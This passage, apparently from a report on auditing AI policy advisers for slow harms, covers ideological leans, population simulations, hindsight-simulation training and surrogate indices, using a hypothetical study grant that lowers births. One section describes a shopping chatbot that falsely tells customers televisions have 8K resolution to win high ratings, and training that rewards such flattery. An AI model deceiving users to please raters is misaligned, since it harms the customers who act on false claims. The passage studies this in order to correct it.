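The trustee voted yes if U was higher with the proposal. All 30 years count equally when α is 1, but the last five years count about 3% as much as the first five when α is 0.5.

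A simpler version used one short-term score and one long-term score. For example, Claude scored universal healthcare for Maria, a Republican manager who cares for elderly parents. Her scores were 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term with the proposal, and 75 and 50 without it. Her vote therefore changes from no to yes when the long term gets more than half the weight. As a delegate, Claude predicted she would vote no.

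Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own position, without specifying a voter. On contested issues, these default positions were mostly liberal. The table shows how often the votes on those issues matched the model's default.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, long term weighted heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
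| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration, for instance, rose from 59% to 92%. Republican voters moved most, with their votes on contested issues matching the model's default 19% of the time under a delegate and 62% under a trustee. The figure for Democrats fell slightly, from 92% to 86%, while the figure for voters earning under $50,000 rose from 54% to 76%.

Trustees did better on issues where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican voters' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. Only GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts less often as a trustee. It supported raising tariffs in 97% of votes under one wording and keeping them low in every vote under another.

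The experiment can't show that trustees reason better about settled questions, because the models' defaults matched the expert view on almost all of them. A model that drifted towards its default would have produced the same improvement. Separating the two explanations would require questions on which the experts and the model's default disagree.

The move towards the default on contested issues may also have other explanations. The table compares predicted votes with long-term wellbeing scores, so some of the change may come from the switch from votes to wellbeing, not from the longer horizon. Some of the change may even be correct, since a voter on a low income might be better off with a universal state pension, whatever her party thinks. That explanation works less well for immigration, where the benefit to an individual voter is much less obvious.

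The voters are invented too, so nobody can check the delegate votes against real ones. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that specially trained models correctly predicted 70–77% of real citizens' choices between pairs of policies, so even a good delegate gets about a quarter wrong.

Even so, the result should concern a ministry that asks its adviser to "consider the long term". There is little evidence about the distant future, so the model's existing lean can influence its advice more. The trustee in this experiment considered only one living voter's wellbeing over 30 years, so the scores could not have included harm to people not yet born, however heavily the researchers weighted the later years.

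These models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones. Newer models' defaults may also be harder to summarise as liberal. Barmettler's models agreed most with Swiss left-wing parties on a questionnaire about policy proposals, but on the referenda the majority agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes. A ministry that wants to know what a longer horizon brings into the advice has to measure its own adviser's defaults on its own kind of decision.

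### Leans in factual predictions

The ministry could instead ask only for forecasts, such as births and tax per worker after 30 years, and leave the judgement to ministers. This is better because ministers can then see which effect drives the recommendation. But forecasts can lean too, as Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*.

Researchers started with 10,490 published findings about cause and effect in economics. In 1,056 of these, people who favour government intervention and people who favour markets would expect different results, as with the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. Four AI models classified the findings, and two economics professors checked a sample of 126, one accepting 94% of the classifications and the other 98%. In 878 of the 1,056 cases, the published result matched one of the two expectations.

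Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the results. On average, the models were right 70% of the time when the result fitted the interventionist view and 60% when it fitted the market view. Matching the questions for difficulty reduced the gap only from 10.5 to 9.5 percentage points. The gap was about 20 points in healthcare and 1 point in trade. Seventeen of the models showed it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the result fitted the market view.

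The models gave the interventionist answer about 60% of the time, but 58% of the published results also pointed that way, so most of the imbalance was accurate. Simply counting the answers in each direction would have been misleading. Where a right answer exists, auditors should compare the adviser's accuracy in each direction. An even split is a suitable standard only for questions that remain open.

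### Advisers from different developers

Comparing several advisers can show whether a lean belongs to one product or to most of them. On broad policy questions, models from different developers give very similar answers. Barmettler gave 66 models from five countries the questionnaire that Swiss politicians fill in before elections. Answers from leading models in 19 families matched one another more closely (92%) than those of members of parliament from the same party (89%). Barmettler detected no effect from a model's country of origin or from whether its developer had released it openly.

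Other studies find that a developer's home country is a poor guide to how a model leans. In the budget study, the two most similar models were the American model Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) used UN General Assembly votes to compare models with the five permanent members of the Security Council. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet were further from the United States than from any of the other four, and DeepSeek was closest to France.

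Similar AI advisers can lean the same way. Yan, Dai and Nie (*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, 2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 vote on behalf of communities in Chicago and Houston on 27 combinations of bus fares, sales taxes and charges for drivers. The two models had similar average preferences, and both were more averse to taxes than a standard planning model. A city that used the second model to check the first would have found agreement and might have taken it for confirmation.

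The similarity between models doesn't extend to every topic. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) asked nine openly available models about preferences for flights, restaurants and consumer products. The models disagreed widely, even about the most popular choices, and switching models changed the results more than rewording the questions did. These weren't policy questions, but the finding is a good reason for a ministry to measure similarity on its own 60 questions.

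### AI and human advisers

Agreement among AI advisers is easier to interpret with human answers to the same questions. In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six models 160 decisions about homelessness in four cities, each with four options. Apart from the smallest, the models made the same first choice about 70–80% of the time. Two human experts from the same city agreed only 20–50% of the time. Each city had only two experts, who each ranked ten local decisions, so the human figures are rough.

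GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, so an auditor who looked only at agreement would have found nothing wrong. But it tended to choose policies for immediate physical safety, while the experts more often chose training, participation and community ties. For people living in cars in South Bend, Indiana, for example, GPT-4.1 recommended a supervised car park, while the expert preferred grants to move them into permanent rooms.

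Le Coz and colleagues also simulated three decisions for Barcelona, and GPT-4.1's choices met people's needs slightly better than the expert's. But the simulation covered two months, too short for most benefits of training or community ties to appear.

*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (Ke, Zhou and Zhao, 2025) found a related weakness in a Chinese comparison. The researchers removed the recommendations from ten papers on social security and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new ones. Experts thought the models were good at systematic design but weak on complex social dynamics, competing interests and financial risk. DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4o on every dimension, so local training may improve advice even if you can't infer much about a model's politics from its developer's nationality.

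These are small studies of older models, but they suggest where to look first. The study grant lowers births partly by changing where young people live and whom they live near, the kind of effect these models tended to undervalue or handle badly. The ministry should put its 60 questions to a group of human analysts as well as to several AI advisers. If the analysts choose the fertility-lowering option about 30 times and only one adviser chooses it 42 times, the ministry can change supplier. If every adviser chooses it about 42 times, changing supplier won't help, and the ministry will need people to check each proposal for effects on families.

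## Simulating what happens if the advice is followed

Evaluators need a simulation to estimate how far births would fall if the ministry followed one recommendation for ninety years. An audit can show that an adviser leans towards small families, but not the size of that effect. The simulation starts from today's population, applies the advice, calculates what people do next, and repeats.

If evaluators can write down how a policy affects people and have data on each step, they should use an explicit model of a life or a population, because anyone can then check and change its assumptions. If they don't know how people will react, they can have language models simulate them. This can reveal reactions nobody had thought of, but the numerical results are much less reliable. Hindsight simulation shows simulated results to the people who rate an adviser's answers, so they don't have to guess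 how the advice will turn out.

### One simulated life

The fullest example comes from personal finance. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated people who follow an AI system's advice on saving and investing every year from the age of 22. They first asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write their own requests for advice. They then created 1,000 simulated people with no savings and repeated these steps for each year of life:

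1. Pick a request written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replace its figures with the simulated person's.
2. Send it to GPT-5.2 and collect the advice.
3. Use a smaller model to turn the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. Draw pay changes, job losses and market returns at random, in line with US data, and update the person's finances.

One simulated 26-year-old earns $68,810 and has $24,380 in savings. Following the advice, she spends $44,378 that year and saves the rest of her after-tax income. A year later she earns $73,016 and has about $43,300.

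The researchers compared the results with the respondents' actual behaviour and with an economic benchmark that calculates the best lifetime plan under the same random events. By most standards the advice was good. Nearly everyone who followed it had more than $10,000 by the age of 30, while over a fifth of the respondents in every age group have less than that. But after a job loss, recommended spending fell by about half, roughly in line with income, even for people with plenty of savings, whereas in the benchmark it barely fell. The advice also favoured saving so strongly that the benchmark could match it only by assuming that people care more about next year's spending than this year's.

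One round of advice would raise the average share of savings held in stocks by about 5 percentage points, but following the advice every year would raise it by as much as 40. Someone reading a single answer would probably have missed this cumulative effect.

Small differences between groups built up too. When the simulation used only requests written by women, average wealth at 60 was 4.1% lower than with men's requests. It was also 4.1% lower with requests from people who had got a financial literacy question wrong, and 5.7% lower with requests from people who hadn't used AI for financial advice before. All the groups faced the same job losses and market returns, so the gaps came entirely from the requests and the answers.

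To test whether the content of a request or the writer's stated gender mattered more, the researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. In a single year, GPT-5.2 recommended putting 1.5 percentage points less into broad stock funds when the request was written by a woman and labeled as a woman's than when it was written by a man and labeled as a man's. About two-thirds of that difference came from what women wrote, and one-third from the label. The experiment split only this one-year difference, not the wealth gap at age 60.

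Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar overall results. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice exactly, which few would. It also treats each person separately, so nobody's choices affect share prices or anyone else's wages. That is reasonable for a study of 1,000 savers, but slow harms often come from people's effects on one another.

### From one life to a population

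A *cohort model* applies the same year-by-year method to a population, following everyone born in the same year as a group. For the study grant, the evaluator also has to separate the women who took the grant from those who didn't. Each year, the model moves the survivors up one age, divides the new eighteen-year-olds into takers and refusers, and calculates births:

births in year t = Σ b(a, g) × W(a, g, t)

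W(a, g, t) is the number of women aged a in group g at time t, and b(a, g) is the birth rate at that age in that group. The sum covers every age and both groups. The babies enter the model at age zero, and the calculation repeats. Song Jian used similar arithmetic in his projections for China, but he treated the birth rate as something officials could set. Here the birth rates have to come from evidence about how women who take the grant behave.

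The evaluator runs the model with and without the grant, keeping everything else the same. Comparing the two runs year by year shows when the loss would become visible. If women had their children evenly between the ages of 20 and 40, annual births would be about 4% below the baseline 12 years after the launch, when half the women of childbearing age had been offered the grant. After 22 years they would be 8% below. The ministry might therefore see births falling well before the first cohort turns 45, although it could easily think women were only postponing having children.

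The evaluator can also ask the adviser for new advice in every simulated year, as in the financial study. The adviser gets only the statistics that the ministry would have by then, and its answer determines the next year's policy. Two advisers might write the same memo at the launch, but in year twelve one might recommend a review and the other might recommend doubling the grant. The first would be much safer, and a test of the original memo would not have shown the difference.

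### Reporting a range

So far the example has assumed that each taker has 0.3 fewer children, but the ministry doesn't know the size of the effect. Suppose the available studies are consistent with anything from no effect to 0.5 fewer children.

| Fewer children per taker | Completed fertility | Births a year after three generations | Shortfall against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 63,000 | none |
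| 0.1 | 1.75 | 57,900 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 1.70 | 53,100 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.65 | 48,500 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 40,200 | 36% |

The evaluator should report the range, from 63,000 births a year down to 40,200. A single average of about 51,000 would hide that the grant might do no harm or cut births by more than a third.

It also helps to state the effect size at which the verdict changes. The threshold in the harm statement is a fall of 0.1 in completed fertility, which the grant reaches if takers have 0.2 fewer children on average. The chance of crossing it would be 60% if every value in the range were equally likely, but the studies give no evidence that they are, so the 60% comes mostly from that assumption. "Is the effect larger than 0.2?" is more useful to a minister than the 60% figure, because researchers can look for evidence on it.

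The evaluator then has to find out which assumption matters most, usually by setting every assumption to a middle value and varying one at a time. The table below does this over ninety years, with middle values of 0.25 fewer children per taker, 50% uptake, a baseline fertility of 1.8 and 30-year generations.

| Assumption | Range tried | Births a year with the grant | Shortfall against the baseline |
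|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer children per taker | 0 to 0.5 | 63,000 to 40,200 | 0% to 36% |
| Share who take the grant | 40% to 60% | 53,100 to 48,500 | 16% to 23% |
| Fertility without the grant | 1.6 to 2.0 | 34,700 to 71,200 | 22% to 18% |
| Length of a generation | 27 to 33 years | 47,100 to 54,000 | 21% to 18% |

Fertility without the grant has the largest effect on the number of births, but it hardly changes the shortfall, because it affects the runs with and without the grant in much the same way. A ministry that looked only at total births might pay for a better national forecast that doesn't help it decide. It should spend the money on finding out how many children people who take the grant have.

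Varying one assumption at a time can understate the worst case. If 60% of young people took the grant and each taker had 0.5 fewer children, the shortfall would be 42%, which is worse than any figure in the table.

### Options that hold up across models

All these figures come from one model, which could be wrong about why births fall. Women who take the grant might only postpone having children and catch up later. The cause might be city life, because flats are small and grandparents live far away, or it might be longer study, wherever it takes place. Existing data might fit all three explanations.

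The evaluator can build a model of each and run several versions of the policy in every model. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Option | Rise in takers' earnings | Fall in fertility if women catch up | Fall if city life is the cause | Fall if longer study is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for long courses in big cities | 6% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Grant for long courses anywhere | 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
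| Grant for shorter courses anywhere | 3% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No grant | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grant for shorter courses stays below the threshold of 0.1 in every model and keeps half the rise in earnings. Rejecting the grant is also safe but gives up the whole rise. If the evaluator had considered only the first two explanations, long courses anywhere would have looked like the best choice. Testing can show that an option is robust only to the models tried, so those models should assume different causes. Ten versions of the city-life model with slightly different rents would add very little.

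The preferred option also depends on how much weight each goal gets. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, searched for combinations of measures against harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. The search selected a few cheap and popular measures when cost, public support and harm reduction had equal weight, but a large and varied set when harm reduction had the most weight. A ministry should see the results under several weightings, or whoever set the weights will have made much of the decision.

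### Societies of language-model agents

An explicit model needs a number for everything, including how likely a couple in a small flat is to have a second child. Some researchers use language models instead. They describe a person's age, job and family, and the model generates what that simulated person, or *agent*, does and says. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs a society of agents step by step, copies it at a chosen moment and changes something in the copy. An evaluator could copy a simulated country on the day before the study grant begins and introduce the grant in only one version.

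At least one institution has changed its procedures after using such a simulation. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes sixteen months of work with a university's emergency team. In the first version, 100 agents spread rumours online. The officials were sceptical of it because nobody could check it against real events. The researchers then simulated the university's graduation ceremony, which they could watch. By spring 2025 the simulation had 3,000 agents, including students and the coordinators who guided them.

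At the real ceremony that May, the researchers saw that more than half of the crowd were relatives and friends of the students. The worst crowding came from students looking for their families, and none of the simulations had included families. In the final version, which had about 13,000 agents, opening an unused exit cut the time needed to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23% in severe weather, while moving the coordinators hardly helped. The university adopted two other proposals from the project, on training coordinators and on using different procedures for different emergencies, and began reviewing whether it was feasible to open the exit.

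The researchers found their omission by watching one ceremony. Nobody can watch the effects of study grants over three generations, so a similar omission in a simulation of births could go unnoticed.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on how well language models predict what real households do over shorter periods. It tested 13 models on 32 tasks from six US surveys, such as predicting a family's spending after the 2008 stimulus payments. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, reduced the error in numerical predictions by 12% compared with assuming that nothing changes. It did about as well on tasks involving a policy or a shock such as losing a job, although it had no special training for them. But a standard statistical method trained on the same surveys reduced the error by 19%, so where survey data exist, an evaluator will probably do better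 to use them in a cohort model. The longest prediction covered ten years, and none was about births.

Patience is an obvious thing to check when simulating decisions about children. Psychologists often describe it with this formula:

value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave nine language models choices between money now and $1,000 later. Only three passed a basic competence test, and all three discounted the future more than people do. In *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) restate this finding as a general weakness of simulated people.

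Newer models seem to have the opposite problem. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire with delays in days. Claude and Gemini had a discount rate (k) of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in a month is worth about $95 today to the models and $72 to people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) found that the prompt also matters, since models trained to reason chose later rewards when it encouraged them to think about the future.

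Either error could distort the study-grant simulation. Agents that are too impatient might take the grant without thinking about children, which would exaggerate the loss of births, while agents that are too patient might plan their families around their degrees and make up more of the delayed births than real women do. An evaluator therefore has to measure the patience of the model in use rather than rely on a general finding about language models.

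Agents also tend to be too alike. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, found that agents given only demographic details gave answers close to the average. Adding a real person's survey answers made the agents' answers more varied, but they still gave too few extreme answers and did worse on questions about time. A fall of 0.3 in average births per woman could mean that many more women have no children, and a simulation would not show this if nearly all its agents answered that they want two.

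Small changes in how agents are described can greatly change a simulation's results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. They described the same personality in prose, as a list and as a table. Changing the format alone shifted GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by only 1. If format can change behavior that much over ten rounds of a game, it could easily cause a simulated fall in births over ninety years that has nothing to do with the grant.

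According to *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026), most agent societies in long simulations struggle to retain the information that matters for decisions, so their behaviour becomes unstable and matches real trends poorly.

### Checking a simulator against real data

Many researchers have checked only whether their agents seem believable. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 studies used believability as their main test. Language models write convincing stories about people, so believable agents are easy to produce, but their believability is little evidence of how a whole population would behave.

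*Economic World Model* (2026), which learns household behaviour from US spending surveys, has a better approach. It tests predictions for individual households, for the spread of behaviour within groups, and for the whole economy. An evaluator could do the same for births, using data that the simulator has not seen:

- For individuals, take women surveyed at twenty and predict how many children they had by forty-five. The simulator should at least beat a simple statistical model.
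- For groups, compare the predicted shares of women with no children, one child, two and more, separately for graduates and non-graduates.
- For the population, start the simulator in 1990 and compare its births with the real ones up to today.
- For the response to policy, simulate a past expansion of universities that reached some regions before others.

A language model's training data may include what happened after 1990, so the population test needs the same precautions against leakage as a backtest. The evaluator should also repeat the main result with reworded descriptions and a different language model. If the shortfall changes from 5% to 30% across these runs, the evaluator should report that the simulator can't estimate it reliably.

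Passing all these tests would still not prove that the forecast for the grant is right. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that nobody observes what would have happened under the policy a government didn't choose, so ordinary tests of predictive accuracy can't validate a comparison between two policies. The paper recommends that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. It also warns that once an imperfect result enters the official record, later modellers may treat it as an established baseline.

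### Rating advice after seeing its results

Simulation can also improve how developers train an adviser. In ordinary training on human feedback, a rater reads an answer and guesses how well it will work. The answer can influence that guess, so the training rewards advice that makes the future sound better than it will be. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before scoring the answer.

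Suppose a customer asks a shopping chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot that falsely says two of them do will please the customer, and the rater may give it a high score. With hindsight simulation, a simulated customer first acts on the advice and buys one. A separate model of the world then works out whether the television meets the customer's needs, and only then does the rater score the advice. The two kinds of score can be written as

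score without hindsight = Σ P(outcome | what the customer believes) × value of the outcome

score with hindsight = Σ P(outcome | what the world model predicts) × value of the outcome

P is the probability of each outcome, given what the customer bought. Flattering advice can change what the customer believes, but the world model doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so an optimistic prediction gets no credit unless it comes true in the simulation.

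Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and online course advising. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and used a larger one to simulate the customer, the rater and the world. In the shopping test, the score was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought something unsuitable. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

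When the model was trained with ordinary feedback, customers' satisfaction rose but their real score fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. When it was trained with hindsight, both rose and the real score became positive. Participants in an online study also got better results from the model trained with hindsight and were more satisfied with it. Although its training covered only shopping, that model also became more truthful on general tests.

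This is encouraging because it addresses the short-sightedness that Denton and colleagues described. But these tasks are very far from policy that affects several generations. In the shopping test, a table of product features determined which answer was right, and no such table exists for births ninety years from now.

If the simulation of the study grant stops after five years, the rater will see a 6% rise in earnings and satisfied graduates, and the memo will look even better in hindsight. The rater also needs to see the results after 30 and 90 years, including the outcomes in the harm statement.

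A ministry can use the same idea without training anything. It could ask one group of reviewers to rate a memo as written and another to rate it after seeing the simulated results. Much lower scores from the second group would suggest that the memo left out something important.

### When the simulator shares the adviser's blind spots

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model give an adviser no incentive to mislead people, because the errors don't depend on what the adviser says. That seems right, but the adviser can still learn the errors. If the world model assumes that women who postpone having children always end up having as many as they otherwise would have, training will teach the adviser to recommend the study grant, which would be an honest mistake.

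The most serious danger in all these methods is that the simulator may miss the same harms as the adviser. An adviser that doesn't connect longer study with births will leave births out of its memo. If the ministry builds its simulator from the same language model, the agents may never discuss children either, and the simulation will appear to confirm the advice. Suppose the adviser misses 10% of slow harms. If the simulator also misses 10%, independently, only 1% go undetected by both. If it instead misses 60% of the harms that the adviser misses, 6% go undetected, and the ministry will be more confident than if it had run no simulation.

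The problem gets worse when a computer searches for the policy with the best simulated result, because the search favors proposals that the simulator overrates. If 1,000 proposals were equally good and the simulator's errors were random, the top one would look better than it is by about 3.2 times the typical size of an error. Barnett and colleagues considered 31 possible measures against political manipulation, which can be combined in about two billion ways. A language model rewrote stories about the future as if a set of measures were in force, and a model trained to match the public's ratings scored how much harm remained. The researchers say that this measures perceived harm reduction and that policymakers should test promising measures by other means. A ministry that skipped those tests could be badly misled.

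Using a model from another company only partly solves the problem, since different companies' models often make the same mistakes. A better second simulator would be of a different kind, such as a cohort model that demographers build from birth records. The harm statement should determine what the simulator measures, because a simulator that doesn't model births can't show a fall in them, however many agents it has.

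Evaluators can also test the simulator for blind spots. They could give it a disguised version of South Korea in the 1970s and see whether fertility falls well below replacement level and stays there. If fertility settles at two children per woman instead, the simulator probably has a built-in assumption that societies correct themselves. Evaluators can also start from the harm, telling several experts that completed fertility has fallen by 0.15 children per woman thirty years after the launch and asking them to explain how the grant caused it. The simulator needs work wherever it cannot represent a plausible explanation, such as grandmothers living too far away to help.

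The people whom the simulation represents may be the best source of such explanations. Luo and colleagues recommend involving them before anyone builds the model, when they can still influence which situations and outcomes it includes. A student at the graduation ceremony could have told the researchers that people look for their parents afterwards. Women in their thirties who studied in big cities could probably tell the ministry a lot about what happened to their plans for children.

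## Predicting long-run effects from early results

The simulated results for the study grant depend mostly on how many fewer children each recipient has. A pilot could measure this directly, but only after about 27 years. Until then, the ministry has only early measurements, such as earnings at twenty-three. It can use one of these as a *proxy*, or stand-in, for the later outcome. Doctors do the same when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, without waiting to see how long patients live.

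One proxy rarely captures all of a policy's effects, so economists often combine several into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-run outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard method.

### How the index works

The method needs two datasets. The first is a trial that records who got the policy and how they were doing soon afterwards, but is too recent to include the long-run outcome. The second is a set of older records on different people, which must include the same early measurements and the long-run outcome but need not show who received any policy. For the study grant, the trial could be a lottery among eighteen-year-olds, with earnings measured five years later, and the older records would cover women now past forty-five.

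Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain the calculation in three steps:

1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the proxies.
2. Use that model to predict the outcome for each person in the trial.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who got the policy with the average for those who didn't.

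If the model is linear, this comes to

predicted long-run effect = b₁ × d₁ + b₂ × d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the policy's effect on the first proxy in the trial, and b₁ is the difference in the long-run outcome associated with a one-unit difference in that proxy in the older records, holding the other proxies constant.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. They set aside the late results from Riverside County and tried to predict them using records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego counties. The programme had raised Riverside's average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

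| Early data used | Average effect so far (points) | Index's prediction for nine years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 6 years | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. Anyone who assumed that the effect in the first eighteen months would continue would have predicted almost twice the true effect. The index came close because the older records showed how weakly early employment carried over into later years.

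This was an easy case, though, because the proxies were mostly early measurements of employment and earnings, and the nine-year average includes the first eighteen months. The nearest equivalent for completed fertility is the number of births by age twenty-three. But that number will be lower among takers whether they are postponing children or will never have them.

### Three assumptions, and how they fail over generations

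The index is right only if three assumptions hold.

Assigning the grant by lottery ensures that the two groups of eighteen-year-olds are alike at the start, as the trial requires, but not that the comparison will still be clean two generations later. Winners and losers compete for the same flats, marry one another and pay into the same pension system. If the ministry then offers the grant to everyone, the losers' children will get it too.

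**The proxies carry the whole effect.** Once an evaluator knows a woman's proxies, knowing whether she got the grant must not improve the prediction of how many children she will have. Economists call this *surrogacy*. It fails if the grant affects births in some way that the proxies don't capture, or if something unmeasured affects both the proxies and births. For example, women with well-off parents may earn more and also get help buying a family home. Earnings and births would then rise together in the records even if a pay rise alone had no effect on births. Over generations, a policy has more time to act in ways that nobody measured at the start. A permanent policy also keeps acting after the early measurements, as when landlords in university cities replace family houses with student rooms.

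The relation between the proxies and the outcome must be the same for people in the trial as for people in the older records. But a woman whose records run to age 45 was 18 at least 27 years ago, when housing, work and ideas about family life may have been very different. To predict births 90 years ahead, the ministry would need 90 years of records and a society that had hardly changed in that time. Even in the California test, the relation differed detectably between Riverside and the other counties, although the prediction was still close.

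Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets can't show whether these assumptions hold, because no person's record contains both the policy and the long-run outcome. Without surrogacy, if the outcome could be any number, the data are consistent with every possible effect. For employment, the possible error is limited because a person either has a job or doesn't. Even so, without surrogacy the eighteen-month estimate for Riverside changes from a gain of 6.1 points to a range from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

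### The surrogate paradox

An index can even predict the wrong direction for an effect. In the *surrogate paradox*, a policy improves a proxy that generally goes with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. The best-known medical case involves drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors expected them to save lives because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of the drugs around 1990, more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo. In a milder failure, a treatment improves the proxy but doesn't help the patient. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) gives the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as an example.

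The study grant can produce the same paradox. Suppose past data show that each 1% increase in earnings is associated with 0.01 more children per person. The grant raises earnings by 6%, so an index based on earnings predicts 0.06 more children per recipient. But longer study and city housing directly reduce the number of children per recipient by 0.36, so the true effect is 0.06 − 0.36 = −0.30. Since half of each cohort takes the grant, the ministry expects completed fertility to rise from 1.80 to 1.83, but it falls to 1.65.

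The data were accurate. Earnings rose by 6%, and women who earned more had slightly more children. A larger trial would give the same wrong answer and make it look more certain.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. For the study grant, they would be:

- women with higher earnings have at least as many children;
- the grant does not lower earnings;
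- among women with the same earnings, those who took the grant have at least as many children as those who didn't.

The grant meets the first two conditions, which are the ones the ministry can check early. It fails the last because women who take the grant have on average 0.36 fewer children than women who earn the same without it.

As with the simulation, the ministry can still calculate how large an unmeasured effect would have to be to change the conclusion. A direct reduction of more than 0.06 children per taker would turn the predicted rise into a fall, and a reduction of 0.26 would reach the harm statement's threshold of 0.2 fewer children per taker. Demographers can judge whether reductions of this size are plausible more easily than whether surrogacy holds.

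A proxy can also give the wrong direction for a long-run effect even when the whole effect passes through it. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, imagine a change that greatly increases use among loyal subscribers but slightly reduces it among those close to cancelling. Total use, the proxy, can then rise while more people cancel.

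Something similar could happen with the study grant. Suppose four in five takers earn 9% more and have family plans that money doesn't change. The rest earn 6% less, perhaps because they dropped out, and each 1% rise or fall in their earnings raises or lowers their number of children by 0.05. On average, earnings still rise by 6%, and each 1% still goes with 0.01 more children, so the index again predicts 0.06 more children per taker. The true effect is 0.2 × (−6) × 0.05, or 0.06 fewer. An evaluator might notice this by looking at the effect on earnings in each group, but not by looking only at the average.

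### Evidence from long social trials

Bernard and colleagues checked the index against nine trials of social programmes in Africa, Asia and Latin America, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. Researchers had followed the participants for 5 to 20 years. For each trial, Bernard and colleagues hid the late results, predicted them from earlier ones, and compared the predictions with the actual results.

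The index's estimates averaged little more than half of the true effect. One likely reason is that the early surveys didn't measure some of the ways the programmes worked. Deworming, for example, might raise adult income partly through schooling, which the surveys recorded, and partly through social skills, which they didn't. The prediction models also tended to pull everyone's predicted outcome towards the average, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

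Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a lower bound on a programme's benefits. This makes sense when the unmeasured effects are in the same direction as the measured ones, as they seem to have been in most of these trials. It would be dangerous advice for slow harms, where the unmeasured effects are in the opposite direction. For the study grant, for example, the "lower bound" would be 0.06 more children per taker.

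The nine trials also show that good predictions in the older records and a narrow margin of error are poor evidence that an index is accurate. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes in those records ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, but the indexes with higher correlations were no closer to the true effects. A model might predict family size very well from how many siblings a woman has, but a grant can't change that number, so the model couldn't be used to estimate the grant's effect. The index's standard errors were on average about half as large as those from measuring the real outcome, because the prediction removes much of the random variation between people, but they don't include the error from any pathway the index leaves out.

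### Evidence from online platforms

Technology companies have far more experience with this problem than governments do. A large platform may run more than 10,000 experiments a year. Most last a few weeks, but managers care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short run and the long run. They thought such reversals appear more often in published work than in practice, because they make interesting papers.

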